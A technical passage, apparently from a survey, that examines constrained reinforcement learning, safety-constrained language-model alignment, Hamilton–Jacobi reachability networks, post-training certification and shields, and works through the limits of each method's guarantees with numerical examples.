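In practice, developers adjust the price during training, raising it when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Near a price of 6, the robot switches to the detour when the price is slightly too high and back to the fast route when it is slightly too low. Its average cost over training can approach ½ even if no single policy along the way has that cost. Paternain and colleagues prove that a method of this kind converges, but their theorem bounds the dual function at the final price, not the cost of the final policy. The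 theorem also assumes that, at every price, reinforcement learning finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within a fixed distance of the best possible value.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed this kind of oscillation in supervised learning. They trained a network to predict whether people would reoffend, under the constraint that changing a person's recorded gender or race should hardly change the prediction. After the accuracy had settled, all but one of the constraints failed in 30–45% of the iterations. At least one constraint failed in 85% of them, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually have produced a network that violated a constraint.

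A standard remedy is to save the networks from many iterations and choose one at random for each use. For the robot, this amounts to the coin toss. Elenter and colleagues call it impractical because of the storage, and they add that it makes individual decisions harder to explain. So they asked when the last network alone is good enough. Let ν be the distance within which the network class can match any function in the ideal class. The known bound on the duality gap is proportional to ν. Their bound on how far the constraint values stray from those of the ideal solution is proportional to √ν. A class that matches functions 100 times more closely improves the first bound by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10. (Both also depend on the prices, which grow as the constraints become harder to meet.)

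In the experiment, the last network satisfied the constraints about as well as the random choice did. Its violations shrank by up to a factor of ten as the model's capacity increased. This is good evidence that larger networks can help with constraints as well as accuracy.

The theorem doesn't cover the robot because it assumes that the training loss is strongly convex in the predictions, which gives the ideal problem a single solution for each weight on the constraint. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so several policies can tie. Adding a suitable penalty to the objective can break such ties, and language-model training normally includes one.

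A limit on expected cost is also a weaker requirement than staying in a safe region throughout a task. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, by Paternain and colleagues, calculates a tighter limit that makes up for the difference. To keep the chance of ever leaving the region within 5% over 100 steps, the paper requires the average chance of being outside it to be at most 0.05% per step. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most 0.05, so the chance of any unsafe step is at most 5%.

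For tasks without a fixed end, the guarantee holds only up to a chosen time. At γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 100 steps, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps must stay below about 0.018. If a network imitates a policy that never leaves the region, the argument about occupancy measures extends the guarantee to the network when ε is below about 0.0000018. These results apply to any policy that meets the tightened limit, whether it is a table or a network. They are useful only once such a policy has been found, and a bound on the duality gap doesn't provide one.

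### Keeping to the limit during learning

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, was an early attempt to control cost at every update. From the current policy, it moves to the nearby policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost meets the limit. "Nearby" means that the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most δ. The new policy's cost can then exceed the limit by at most

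√(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest change in expected cost, at any state, from following the new policy for one step and then the old one. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the permitted excess is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To bring the permitted excess down to 1, δ would have to be about 0.000000005, which would make learning extremely slow.

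Even this bound holds only if each update is solved exactly. The implementation uses linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, all estimated from samples. On Safety Gym, OpenAI's 2019 set of simulated robot tasks, CPO often exceeded its cost limit, while simpler methods that adjust a penalty on cost stayed closer to the limit. Newer methods have improved on these results, but in Wagner and colleagues' comparison, none came close to perfect safety on the hardest tasks.

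Stronger assumptions allow a stronger guarantee. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, satisfies its limit in every episode of learning. It has to start from a known policy that satisfies the limit by some margin ξ. The algorithm estimates the safety of each candidate policy, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, and considers only candidates that still satisfy the limit. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to its reward estimates, which makes it more likely to try policies it has little data on.

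Early in training, the allowance for uncertainty can be so large that no policy passes the test. The algorithm therefore runs the known safe policy until it has a good estimate of how safe that policy is. After that, some mixtures of the safe policy and the optimal one always pass. In a simplified version with one decision per episode, Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of these cautious episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. It also grows with 1/ξ², so halving the margin ξ can quadruple it.

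Earlier algorithms achieved safety in every episode in tabular problems, but the computation they needed grew with the number of states. The new algorithm avoids this by assuming that the values are linear in a fixed set of features, and its safety guarantee depends on that assumption. If the true values are not linear, more data will shrink the allowance for uncertainty around a wrong estimate. The algorithm could then assign little uncertainty to a value that is wrong for two different states, like the single value that the agent had to give both the treasure room and the tiger room.

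Its bound on lost reward is also very loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total loss over K episodes is at most √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, for d features and H steps per episode. With d = H = 10 and ξ = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 100 billion episodes have passed. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, but it covers only the expected safety of each policy, so an individual episode can still be unsafe.

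### Language models with a safety constraint

Developers of language models can pose the same kind of problem. They maximize a score for helpfulness, r, while requiring an average safety score, g, of at least zero. As usual in training from human preferences, they also subtract β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Over all possible distributions of responses, expected scores are linear and the KL penalty is convex, so Slater's condition is enough to close the duality gap. For any price λ there is a single best policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to

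π_ref(y | x) exp[(r(x, y) + λg(x, y)) / β].

This removes the ties in the robot example. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the formula to write the dual function explicitly. The function is convex and can be estimated from the reference model's responses, so developers can find the right λ before any training and then train the model once, with r + λg as its reward. Stepwise alignment, another method from 2024, uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product. Developers can train a model for helpfulness first and then train the resulting model for safety, and in the ideal case they reach the same policy.

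Both methods assume that training can reach the ideal policy. An example in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows how sensitive the outcome can be. It has one prompt and two responses. The first response has a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has scores of 0 and 0.3. The average safety score is at least zero if the model gives the first response no more than 30% of the time. The reference model gives it exactly 30% of the time, and β is 0.05.

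The correct penalty weight is 1. In the formula, lowering it to 0.9 multiplies the odds of the unsafe response by e², or about 7.4, and raises its probability from 30% to 76%. An error of the same size in the scores the network has effectively learned would have the same effect. One-shot training keeps the weight fixed, so the method doesn't correct it if the trained network is less safe than the ideal policy.

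*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) goes back to adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, but trains the network almost to completion for each value. It bounds the shortfall in both the objective and the constraints, up to a term for what the network can't represent. The robot example lacked this kind of guarantee, which covers the returned policy as well as the optimal value. The remaining question is how large that term is.

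Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, give an explicit formula for the effect of this term on the duality gap. They trained models to translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The reward was 1 for a query with the correct result and 0 otherwise. The constraints required at least 95% of responses to satisfy each of several simple tests, such as having the right format and containing a query that runs. Suppose all scores are at most B in size, and that the network can match any policy to within ν, both in the probabilities of whole responses and in the KL penalty. The duality gap within the network's own class is then at most

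(β + B + Bλ)ν,

where λ is the sum of the optimal prices for slightly tighter constraints.

The bound follows from tightening every constraint by Bν and taking the best unrestricted policy for the tightened problem. A network within ν of that policy still meets the original constraints, because a difference of ν in the probabilities changes each average score by at most Bν. The imperfect match lowers the objective by at most (B + β)ν, and tightening the constraints lowers it by at most Bλν. So the class contains a nearly optimal policy that meets the constraints, though the bound does not establish whether training finds it. For the robot with two committed routes, no such policy exists.

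The formula has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because it treats an entire response as one action. The length of the task affects ν instead. If the ideal policy is certain of every token and the network gives other tokens a total probability of 0.0005 at each step, the chance of at least one deviation in 300 tokens is about 14%. The total difference in probabilities is twice that, so ν is at least about 0.28.

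Taken literally, the assumption about ν is far too strong for any language model. A model with 3 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 48 billion different settings. For 100 billion prompts with two possible responses each, there are 2 to the power of 100 billion ways to assign a response to every prompt. No setting can be closer than 1 to two different assignments, so some assignments are at least 1 away from every setting. Hence ν is at least 1, and the bound is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. The derivation above requires much less, only that the network match one policy on average over the prompts. That may well hold approximately, but Chen and colleagues don't estimate the distance.

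With the paper's method, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 82.0% of the questions correctly on the development set of Spider, a standard benchmark, compared with 79.3% for the paper's reproduction of an older method with hand-designed rewards. The advantage was smaller for the larger models, and on one benchmark the published figure for the older method was higher. All the constraint scores improved during training and levelled off. The benchmark comparisons measure only the accuracy of the queries, so they don't test whether the 95% limits hold on new questions.

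### Does the last model converge?

Developers deploy the model from the end of training, so convergence on average is of limited use to them. Li and colleagues set out to prove that the last model converges too. They illustrate the difficulty with a game in which one player tries to maximize the product of two numbers and the other tries to minimize it. When both players follow their gradients simultaneously, they spiral away from the solution, and with a step size of 0.6 their distance from it grows by about 17% per step. To dampen this rotation, Li and colleagues update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier using a prediction of the other's next value.

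For unrestricted distributions, they prove that the distance of the last policy and Lagrange multiplier from the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step. In the example with two responses, their method converged while the standard updates kept oscillating. The method stops the robot from flipping between routes, as long as there is a KL penalty and every response has its own adjustable probability.

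The theorem extends to networks with an added error term, which depends on p_min, the smallest probability that the policy gives to any allowed response. Part of this term grows with 1/p_min². With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The bound is then informative only if the errors in each update are smaller than about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. Ruling out most responses in advance would help, but the number left would still have to be tiny compared with the range of ordinary text.

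A more basic problem with the extension is that the saddle point may not exist. The theorem measures the distance to a saddle point, a policy and a Lagrange multiplier that are each optimal given the other, and one exists only if the duality gap is zero. For networks, Li and colleagues assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy in the class to satisfy the constraints strictly. In a convex problem, that would make the gap zero. But the robot with two committed routes also satisfies Slater's condition, since the detour has zero cost, and its gap is 3. One of the lemmas behind the extension treats the set of network policies as convex, although the paper assumes only that the set of parameters is convex.

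A smooth network with a single parameter can have the same problem. Suppose it chooses among a risky answer that earns 10 at a cost of 1, a safe answer that earns 4 and a useless answer that earns nothing. The limit on expected cost is ½. The network gives these answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and e³, where θ can be anything from −10 to 10. At θ = 10 it almost always gives the risky answer, and at θ = −10 it almost always gives the safe one. To move between these extremes, θ has to pass through values that favour the useless answer.

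The best setting within the limit is close to θ = 3, where the network gives the risky answer half the time and the useless one almost all the rest. Its expected reward is about 5. An even mixture of the two extremes would have an expected reward of about 7, but no value of θ produces that mixture, so the duality gap is about 2. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and the network at θ = 0 as the reference policy, the gap is still about 1.9. All the theorem's conditions hold, including a convex set of parameters and a positive probability for every answer, and we can also suppose that each update is computed without error. The last model still has no saddle point to converge to.

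Large language models may still have small duality gaps. If a flexible network can nearly represent the required mixtures, the bound from *ConstrainedSQL* makes the gap small. But showing this requires evidence about how well the network can represent those mixtures, which Slater's condition doesn't provide.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a language model with 7 billion parameters, choosing step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. Their method met the safety constraint in training, while the standard one ended up less safe. Their method also scored higher on both helpfulness and safety in the final evaluation. However, the experiment used a common clipped update for the policy and applied the prediction only to the Lagrange multiplier, so it tests a simplified variant of the algorithm in the theorem.

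This experiment constrained the average score from a learned cost model, itself a network fitted to human judgements. Good scores on harmless prompts can therefore offset bad scores on dangerous ones. If 95 responses have a safety score of 1 and five have a score of −19, the average is zero and the constraint holds. The final evaluation used the same kind of learned scores, so a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores as safe could count as safe in both training and the test.

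## Safe sets with a learned boundary

A limit on expected cost still allows some episodes to end in a crash. To keep a robot from ever crashing, engineers need to know from which states the best possible control can keep it out of danger. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability defines a function whose sign separates these safe states from those where no control can avoid danger. Nobody can compute this function exactly for systems with more than a few variables, so researchers fit a neural network to it. The network's errors can make the system too cautious or make it treat unsafe states as safe.

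### The smallest future margin

Let g(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative numbers for states inside one. With time τ remaining, the safety value is

V(τ, x) = max over controls of [ the smallest margin g on the path from x during the next τ seconds ].

If something works against the controller, such as wind or a hostile aircraft, the definition assumes the worst disturbance. The value here is a minimum, so one collision makes it negative whatever happens before or after. The values in earlier sections were sums, in which good steps could make up for bad ones.

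Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 45 metres from a wall, its value is 5 because the closest it has to come to the wall is 5 metres. At 35 metres, its value is −5, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet, because it is 5 metres short of the distance it needs to stop. For distance d and speed v, the value is d − v²/10, provided the horizon is long enough for the car to stop.

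A safety filter uses this function, V, to decide when to override another controller. The simplest kind does not intervene while V is positive. When V reaches zero, at the boundary of the safe set, the filter switches to the control that raises V fastest, which it finds from the slopes of V. For the car, that control is full braking.

The other common certificate is a control barrier function h. Every state with h ≥ 0 must meet the safety constraints, and in each such state some available control must limit how fast h falls, with the limit shrinking to zero as h does. At the boundary, where h = 0, the controller can therefore keep h from falling, so the system can stay where h ≥ 0.

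For the car, d − v²/10 is a valid barrier function because full braking holds it constant. The function d − v²/8 is also valid, but it is based on weaker brakes and so excludes some safe states. The function d − v²/16 is not valid because it is based on braking at 8 metres per second squared, which this car can't do, so the set it defines includes states from which the car will hit the wall. There are usually many valid barrier functions, whereas the Hamilton–Jacobi value is unique and gives the largest possible safe set.

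Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compared certificates backed by a theorem with learned certificates that had no proof, using a simulated race car with five state variables. A standard "high-order" barrier function had a false-safe rate of 25.5%, and the car completed only 68 of 100 trials without a collision. The theorem behind this function ignores limits on steering and acceleration, so its guarantee does not carry over to the simulated car. The tested version also left out the limits on speed and turn rate. With several of the learned certificates, the car completed 99% to 100% of trials.

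### From a grid to a network

The classical method computes V on a grid of states. Wang and colleagues used about 159 million nodes (122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17) for their car. A sixth variable with 50 nodes would bring this to 8 billion. A quadrotor model with 13 variables would need about 8 × 10¹⁶ nodes, even with a coarse 20 for each variable. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions. Lin and Bansal (2023) put it at five in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*.

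DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a network that takes a state and a remaining time as inputs. It needs no table of correct values for training, because the exact V satisfies a known equation. Let H be the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V by moving through the state space against the worst disturbance, and define the residual as

r = ∂V/∂τ − H.

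The exact value never exceeds the current margin (V ≤ g), and its residual is never positive (r ≤ 0). At every state, at least one of these is an equality. When no time is left, V equals g. DeepReach samples random states and times and trains the network to bring the larger of r and V − g as close to zero as possible.

The network would equal V if the residual were zero everywhere. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this never happens in practice, because the residual is nonzero at most points.

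Reinforcement learning offers another route when engineers have a simulator but no equations. The exact update sets V(x) to the smaller of g(x) and the best value reachable in one step. It has no discount factor and isn't a contraction, so the convergence argument for ordinary value iteration fails. The usual repair adds a discount factor γ:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), best next V }.

Discounting makes the update a contraction but changes the function that the network is supposed to learn. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable collision n steps ahead and −1 from then on. The exact value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value is positive whenever the collision is 69 or more steps away, so even a perfect solution of the discounted equation misclassifies the state as safe. At γ = 0.9995, which Wang and colleagues used, the threshold is 1,386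 steps.

### Overestimates and underestimates

The car from the earlier example is still travelling at 20 metres per second but is now 38 metres from the wall, where the true value is −2. If the estimate is 3 too high, the filter gets a value of +1, lets the car drive on and intervenes when it is too late to stop. If the estimate is 3 too low everywhere, the car brakes 3 metres earlier than necessary. DeepReach's training loss penalizes these errors equally.

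One might hope that they at least occur equally often. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, proved that a perfect fit at almost every point can still be wrong, and then only in the dangerous direction. If a function starts from the correct margins and satisfies the equation everywhere except on a set of zero volume, it lies on or above the true value. (The proof assumes that there is no disturbance, and that the function has no arbitrarily steep slopes.)

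A simple case shows how this can happen. A robot moves towards a wall at constant speed and can steer sideways at up to 1 metre per second. The wall has a gap that is 20 centimetres too narrow, so even a perfectly centred robot arrives with a margin of −0.1 metres. Only the margin at the wall matters. With t seconds left and an offset of x metres from the centre, the true value is

−0.1 − max(|x| − t, 0),

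which is always negative. Now consider −0.1 − |x| + t. It has the right value at the wall, and it satisfies the same equation wherever it has a slope, because it changes at rate 1 both over time and sideways. Yet for a centred robot with one second left it gives +0.9, as if the robot could fit through the gap by starting further away. The function breaks the equation only on the centre line, where |x| has a corner, and random samples almost never land exactly there. A smooth network would round off the corner and have a large residual nearby, but a narrow band adds little to an average.

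Combining exact values can also produce overestimates. Suppose an engineer computes the value for each obstacle separately and takes the smallest. A robot in a dead end may be able to avoid each obstacle individually but not all of them together, in which case the smallest value is positive even though the true value is negative. In Jang and Xiao's tests with a simulated car, a version of this method with nearly exact single-obstacle values classified unsafe states as safe in every setting with several discs. In the dead ends, 1.3% of its runs ended in a collision.

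### Training for errors on the safe side

An approximation can guarantee safety without satisfying the equation exactly. Suppose a smooth function V satisfies only the two inequalities, V ≤ g and r ≤ 0, everywhere. If the controller always picks the action that raises V fastest, r ≤ 0 ensures that V doesn't fall along the path as time runs out. Since V ≤ g, the margin is never below V, so if V starts above zero, the margin stays above zero to the end. Such a function is a subsolution, which can be lower than the exact solution but never higher.

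ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, trains a network towards a subsolution. It builds the first inequality into the network's output:

V_θ(τ, x) = g(x) − τ × (a positive number computed by the network).

The network can't exceed the margin whatever its parameters, so this part of the guarantee holds for the fitted network itself. In the same experiments, DeepReach exceeded the margin by up to 0.028. MADR, a variant that also trains on simulated trajectories with an adversary, exceeded it by up to 0.045.

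The second inequality depends on slopes, and the architecture can't enforce it. ConDR encourages it with the loss max(0, r + ε), which is zero once the residual is at or below −ε. Because of the margin ε, a residual that misses this target by less than ε is still negative.

A network can minimize this loss alone by classifying every state as unsafe, which is useless. ConDR therefore adds a term that pushes at least one of the two conditions to be tight at each point, and a weaker term that discourages residuals far below −ε. When Givens and colleagues removed both terms and set ε to zero, the network did classify every state as unsafe. It was a perfect subsolution, but because it classified no states as safe, its guarantee covered none of the test flights. Of those flights, 34.8% ended in a collision, compared with 17.8% with no filter. The filter was always in control, and the network's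 slopes gave it no useful direction.

The main theorem concerns V_ε, the exact solution of the equation with the residual's target shifted to −ε:

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V.

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original problem. The lower bound holds because subtracting ετ from the true value lowers its time derivative by ε without changing its slopes in space, which gives a subsolution of the shifted problem. In most of the experiments, ε was 0.02 and the horizon was one second, so the ideal object is at most 0.02 too cautious. For comparison, two aircraft in the tests collide at a distance of 0.25.

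In practice, the trained network V_θ is used instead of V_ε, so a corollary covers it. If the network's residual is at most δ everywhere, then by the argument above V_θ can fall by at most δ per second. Hence V_θ ≤ V + δτ, and states where V_θ exceeds δ times the full horizon are safe. This guarantee applies to a fitted approximation, but it requires the residual bound to hold everywhere.

Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random points. With 99.9% confidence, δ bounds the violation on 99% of the sampled distribution. They acknowledge that this isn't a formal certificate, because the remaining 1% could contain violations of any size. On the quadrotor, δ was 0.158. Training had aimed for a residual of −0.085, so the margin was too small to cover all the error.

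Even so, with one-sided training, ConDR's networks violated one of the inequalities on only 1% to 3% of sampled states, compared with 25% to 52% for the baselines. Where Givens and colleagues could compute the true value, ConDR's value was on the safe side of it at 96% and 99% of states. In the six-variable aircraft problem, ConDR misclassified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach.

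In the three-variable version, the averages were 0.09% for ConDR and 0.22% for DeepReach. Four of ConDR's five training runs had no such states, so the fifth had about 0.45%, about twice DeepReach's average. Someone who deploys a single network can't count on getting one of the four runs without such states.

The collision rates show how much of this carried over to control:

| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
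|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

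ConDR had the fewest collisions in every test, and except on the quadrotor it hardly intervened more often than the other methods. In the last two tests, some collisions may have been unavoidable because no one could check whether the starting states were safe. But all the aircraft tests in the table began from states known to be safe, so an exact filter would have prevented every collision in them. The six-variable problem is the same encounter as the three-variable one, described in absolute rather than relative coordinates. The extra variables made the function harder to fit, and ConDR's collision rate against the learned pursuer rose from 0.4% to 7.8%.

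Wrong labels probably don't explain most of these failures, since ConDR classified so few unsafe states as safe. The evasive action comes from the network's slopes, which can be quite wrong even when its values are nearly right. In a clear example of this, Jang and Xiao trained DeepReach on a large room full of obstacles. At least 99.3% of the states it classified as safe were safe, but its own controller still crashed from 13% of them.

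Givens and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of using an ordinary DeepReach network and raising the level at which the filter intervenes. In the three-variable problem, the baselines reached zero collisions only when they intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR. But in the six-variable problem, DeepReach's unsafe set was no larger than ConDR's when both had the same false-safe rate. One-sided training therefore places the boundary better in some problems, but in others it does little more than shift it, much as raising the level does.

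Jang and Xiao trained one network for many obstacle layouts, with a loss that rewards labeling more states safe and penalizes positive residuals. When more obstacles are nearby than the network can take as input, their method replaces pairs of them with one larger disc that covers both. This error is also one-sided, since it can only make the robot more cautious. In nine settings with a simulated car, they found no collisions and no false-safe states beyond the tolerance of their grid. In three other, more crowded settings, two of 48,000 runs with eight obstacles ended in a collision, and one scene contained a few false-safe states. They write that "no formal soundness is asserted", because training encourages the inequality on the residual but does not enforce it.

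### Certification after training

Lin and Bansal test the trained network as it is. Ideally, they would find the highest value the network gives to any state from which its controller fails, and accept only states above that level. This would prove that the accepted states are safe, but it would require checking every state. A single badly overestimated state could also raise the level so high that almost no states would be accepted.

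Their method therefore accepts a small rate of failure and measures it:

1. Choose a level and call every state above it safe.
2. Draw N states at random from this set.
3. Simulate the network's own controller from each of them and count the failures, k.
4. Find the smallest failure rate ε at which k or fewer failures would be very unlikely.

The last step uses the binomial distribution. If

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

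then with confidence 1 − β, the controller fails from at most a fraction ε of the set. With no failures the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N. To show a failure rate of at most 0.1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, one needs about 13,800 simulations without a failure. If one of them fails, the number rises to about 16,700.

None of this depends on the number of state variables or how the network was trained. Because the test runs the controller, it detects wrong slopes as well as wrong labels.

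Lin and Bansal applied the method to three cars that have to avoid each other, a problem with nine variables. When they allowed no failures in the sample, they could assure 99.999% safety for a set covering 56% of the state space. When they tolerated some failures, the set grew to 81% of the state space, at 99.974% safety. The larger set is much more useful, but the permitted failure rate is 26 times as high. They also proved that conformal prediction, a widely used method for putting error bounds on any model's outputs, gives the same bound.

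The number of samples needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Lin and Bansal set β, the allowed chance of a wrong bound, to 10⁻¹⁶, which with no failures takes less than three times as many samples as 10⁻⁶. Such a small β also makes it possible to try several levels on the same data, since a thousand attempts would raise the chance of a wrong bound to at most 10⁻¹³.

The test can't repair a poor network. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, Lin and Bansal found no level that gave 99.99% safety. They then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting overestimates a thousand times as heavily as underestimates, and recovered a safe set with a volume of 0.19. In the large room where Jang and Xiao's DeepReach model crashed so often, the same kind of test reduced the share of states that could be called safe to 4%, compared with 78% for their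 own one-sided model.

The probability in the bound is taken over starting states drawn at random from the certified set, usually uniformly. It isn't the chance of a crash per trip, and it doesn't limit the risk from each individual state, because a set that is 99.9% safe may contain a small region from which the controller always fails.

Real tasks are likely to lead to the difficult states, because a filter only matters near the boundary. In Jang and Xiao's tests with few obstacles, a quadrotor using their model crashed in 0.01% of runs that started from states the model classified as safe. The rate was about 0.3% for runs that started from such states within half a metre of an obstacle.

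The claim also depends on the simulator. If the simulator models the brakes incorrectly, the count of safe runs will carry the same error. A run counts as safe if nothing goes wrong before it ends, and the runs in these studies last one or two seconds. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, so the bound doesn't cover an opponent who looks for the controller's weak spots.

### Checking every state

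If the network is small enough, safety can be proved for every state in the claimed set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and systems with two to six variables. An exact solver checks that every state in the claimed set meets the constraints and that the backup controller's next step stays in the set, which rules out the small regions of failure that a sampled bound allows. The certified sets contain between 45% and 97% of the states from which the backup controller is actually safe.

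The theorem applies to a network that imitates the system's dynamics, and it assumes that the imitation is exact throughout the certified set. Clement and colleagues tested a certificate for a model racing car in a more realistic simulation, with a steering delay and sensor errors that the verified model didn't have. The backup controller alone collided in four of five runs. The complete filter, which also brakes when it predicts that the car will leave the certified set, had no collisions in five runs, but the 95% binomial upper bound on its collision rate is still 45%.

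### Learning a boundary that nobody crosses

A network learning the boundary of a safe set needs examples of states that lead to violations. When the policy collects its own training data, these examples become rarer as the policy improves. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs from some state end in a violation. Those 100 or so violations are enough to estimate the risk with a relative error of roughly 10%. If the policy improves until only 0.01% of runs fail, the expected number of violations is one, and there is a 37% chance that none occur and the state appears perfectly safe.

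Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the estimated boundary becomes less accurate, and the policy then becomes less safe because it relies on that boundary. Their main example of a safety function is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. It is 1 at a violation and 0 in states from which no violation will occur.

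They proved an upper bound on the relative error of this estimate that grows with the variance of N, and showed that under certain assumptions N has a larger variance under a safer policy. But a growing upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself grows. For example, one term of this bound stays the same however many runs one averages, although the actual error of the average shrinks to zero.

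The experiments are more convincing. Yang and colleagues trained a second policy to cause violations while staying close to the main one. It switches on when more than 95% of the states look safe, and then collects half of the data. Because this changes the mix of states, the method weights each sample by how likely the main policy would have been to produce it. (It estimates these weights from single trajectories, which adds an approximation of its own.)

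Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all of 14 simulated tasks, and the main policy's violations kept spiking until the end of training. Adding the second policy made violations about ten times as common in the data in most tasks, with the same total number of samples. In the four tasks where Yang and colleagues compared the estimates with measured outcomes, the errors were clearly smaller, and the main policy's violations stayed close to zero.

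The learned boundary still differs from the one in the definition. A state is strictly safe only if the function is exactly zero there, but fitting errors make the network's output positive almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues therefore treat any value up to 0.1 as safe. If γ is 0.99, this threshold counts a state as safe even when a violation is certain to happen 230 steps later.

When Clement and colleagues trained certificates for a robot arm, uniform random sampling also found too few violations to produce a verified certificate within 5,000 rounds of training. A search that maps whole regions where the certificate fails and then samples from them certified 70% of the feasible states, compared with 49% for a method that looks for one violation at a time.

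Both remedies need a place where violations do no harm. Yang and colleagues designed their method for simulators because a policy that deliberately drives into obstacles would wreck a real robot. The network learns the simulator's boundary from the extra crashes, and the real boundary may be somewhere else.

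## Guarantees that depend on a learned model of the environment

Without a trustworthy simulator, a system has to estimate from data how its environment responds to its actions. A safety proof can allow for errors in these estimates if there is a known limit on their size. Proofs for shields, safe Bayesian optimization and learning from old records therefore assume either a correct model or error bars that contain the true values. In practice, researchers often replace valid error bars with substitutes that are easier to compute.

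### Shields with and without a known model

A shield is a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those that are too risky. In *RECREG*, the task policy proposes the actions and the backup policy supplies the replacements. Before each step, the shield calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. The shield allows the action if this probability is below the risk budget for that step, and otherwise replaces it.

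According to the main theorem, the total risk is at most ε if the step budgets add up to no more than ε and the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. The theorem holds for any task policy, even a badly trained one.

As stated, though, the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose ε is 0.02, with a budget of 0.01 for each of two steps. In the first state, the shield rejects the proposed action, and the backup policy fails with probability 0.019. In the second state, the backup policy has no risk of failure, but the shield allows a task action that fails with probability 0.009. Both conditions hold, yet the total risk is about 0.028. The proof works if the backup policy's initial risk is also subtracted from the budget. Without this correction, the total risk can exceed ε but stays below 2ε.

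The exact version calculates this risk from known transition probabilities. The model-based version estimates those probabilities by counting how often each action led to each next state. Its proof assumes that if an action is too risky in the long run, the excess risk already appears within a look-ahead of H steps. It also assumes that the estimated probability of any next event is within ε′/H of the true value, for every state and action. Over H steps these errors add up to at most ε′, and the shield subtracts ε′ from its budget, so errors of that size can only make the shield more cautious.

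To get estimates this accurate with confidence 1 − δ, the proof requires the agent to visit each pair of state and action at least

2 (H/ε′)² ln( |S| |A| (2^|S| − 2) / δ )

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 5 actions, a look-ahead of 10 steps and ε′ = δ = 0.01, that is about 160 million visits to each of 500 pairs. Since ε′ must also be smaller than the step budget, dividing a total risk of 1% equally among 100 steps raises the number to more than 1.6 trillion. The formula allows for actions that could lead to any state at all, so a grid where each action has only a few possible outcomes would need far fewer visits.

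A more basic difficulty is that the guarantee holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times, including the dangerous actions that the shield is meant to prevent.

The model-free version learns the risk of each action directly, without estimating transition probabilities. Its guarantee holds only in the limit, as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The shield eventually stops making mistakes, but the proof does not bound how long this takes.

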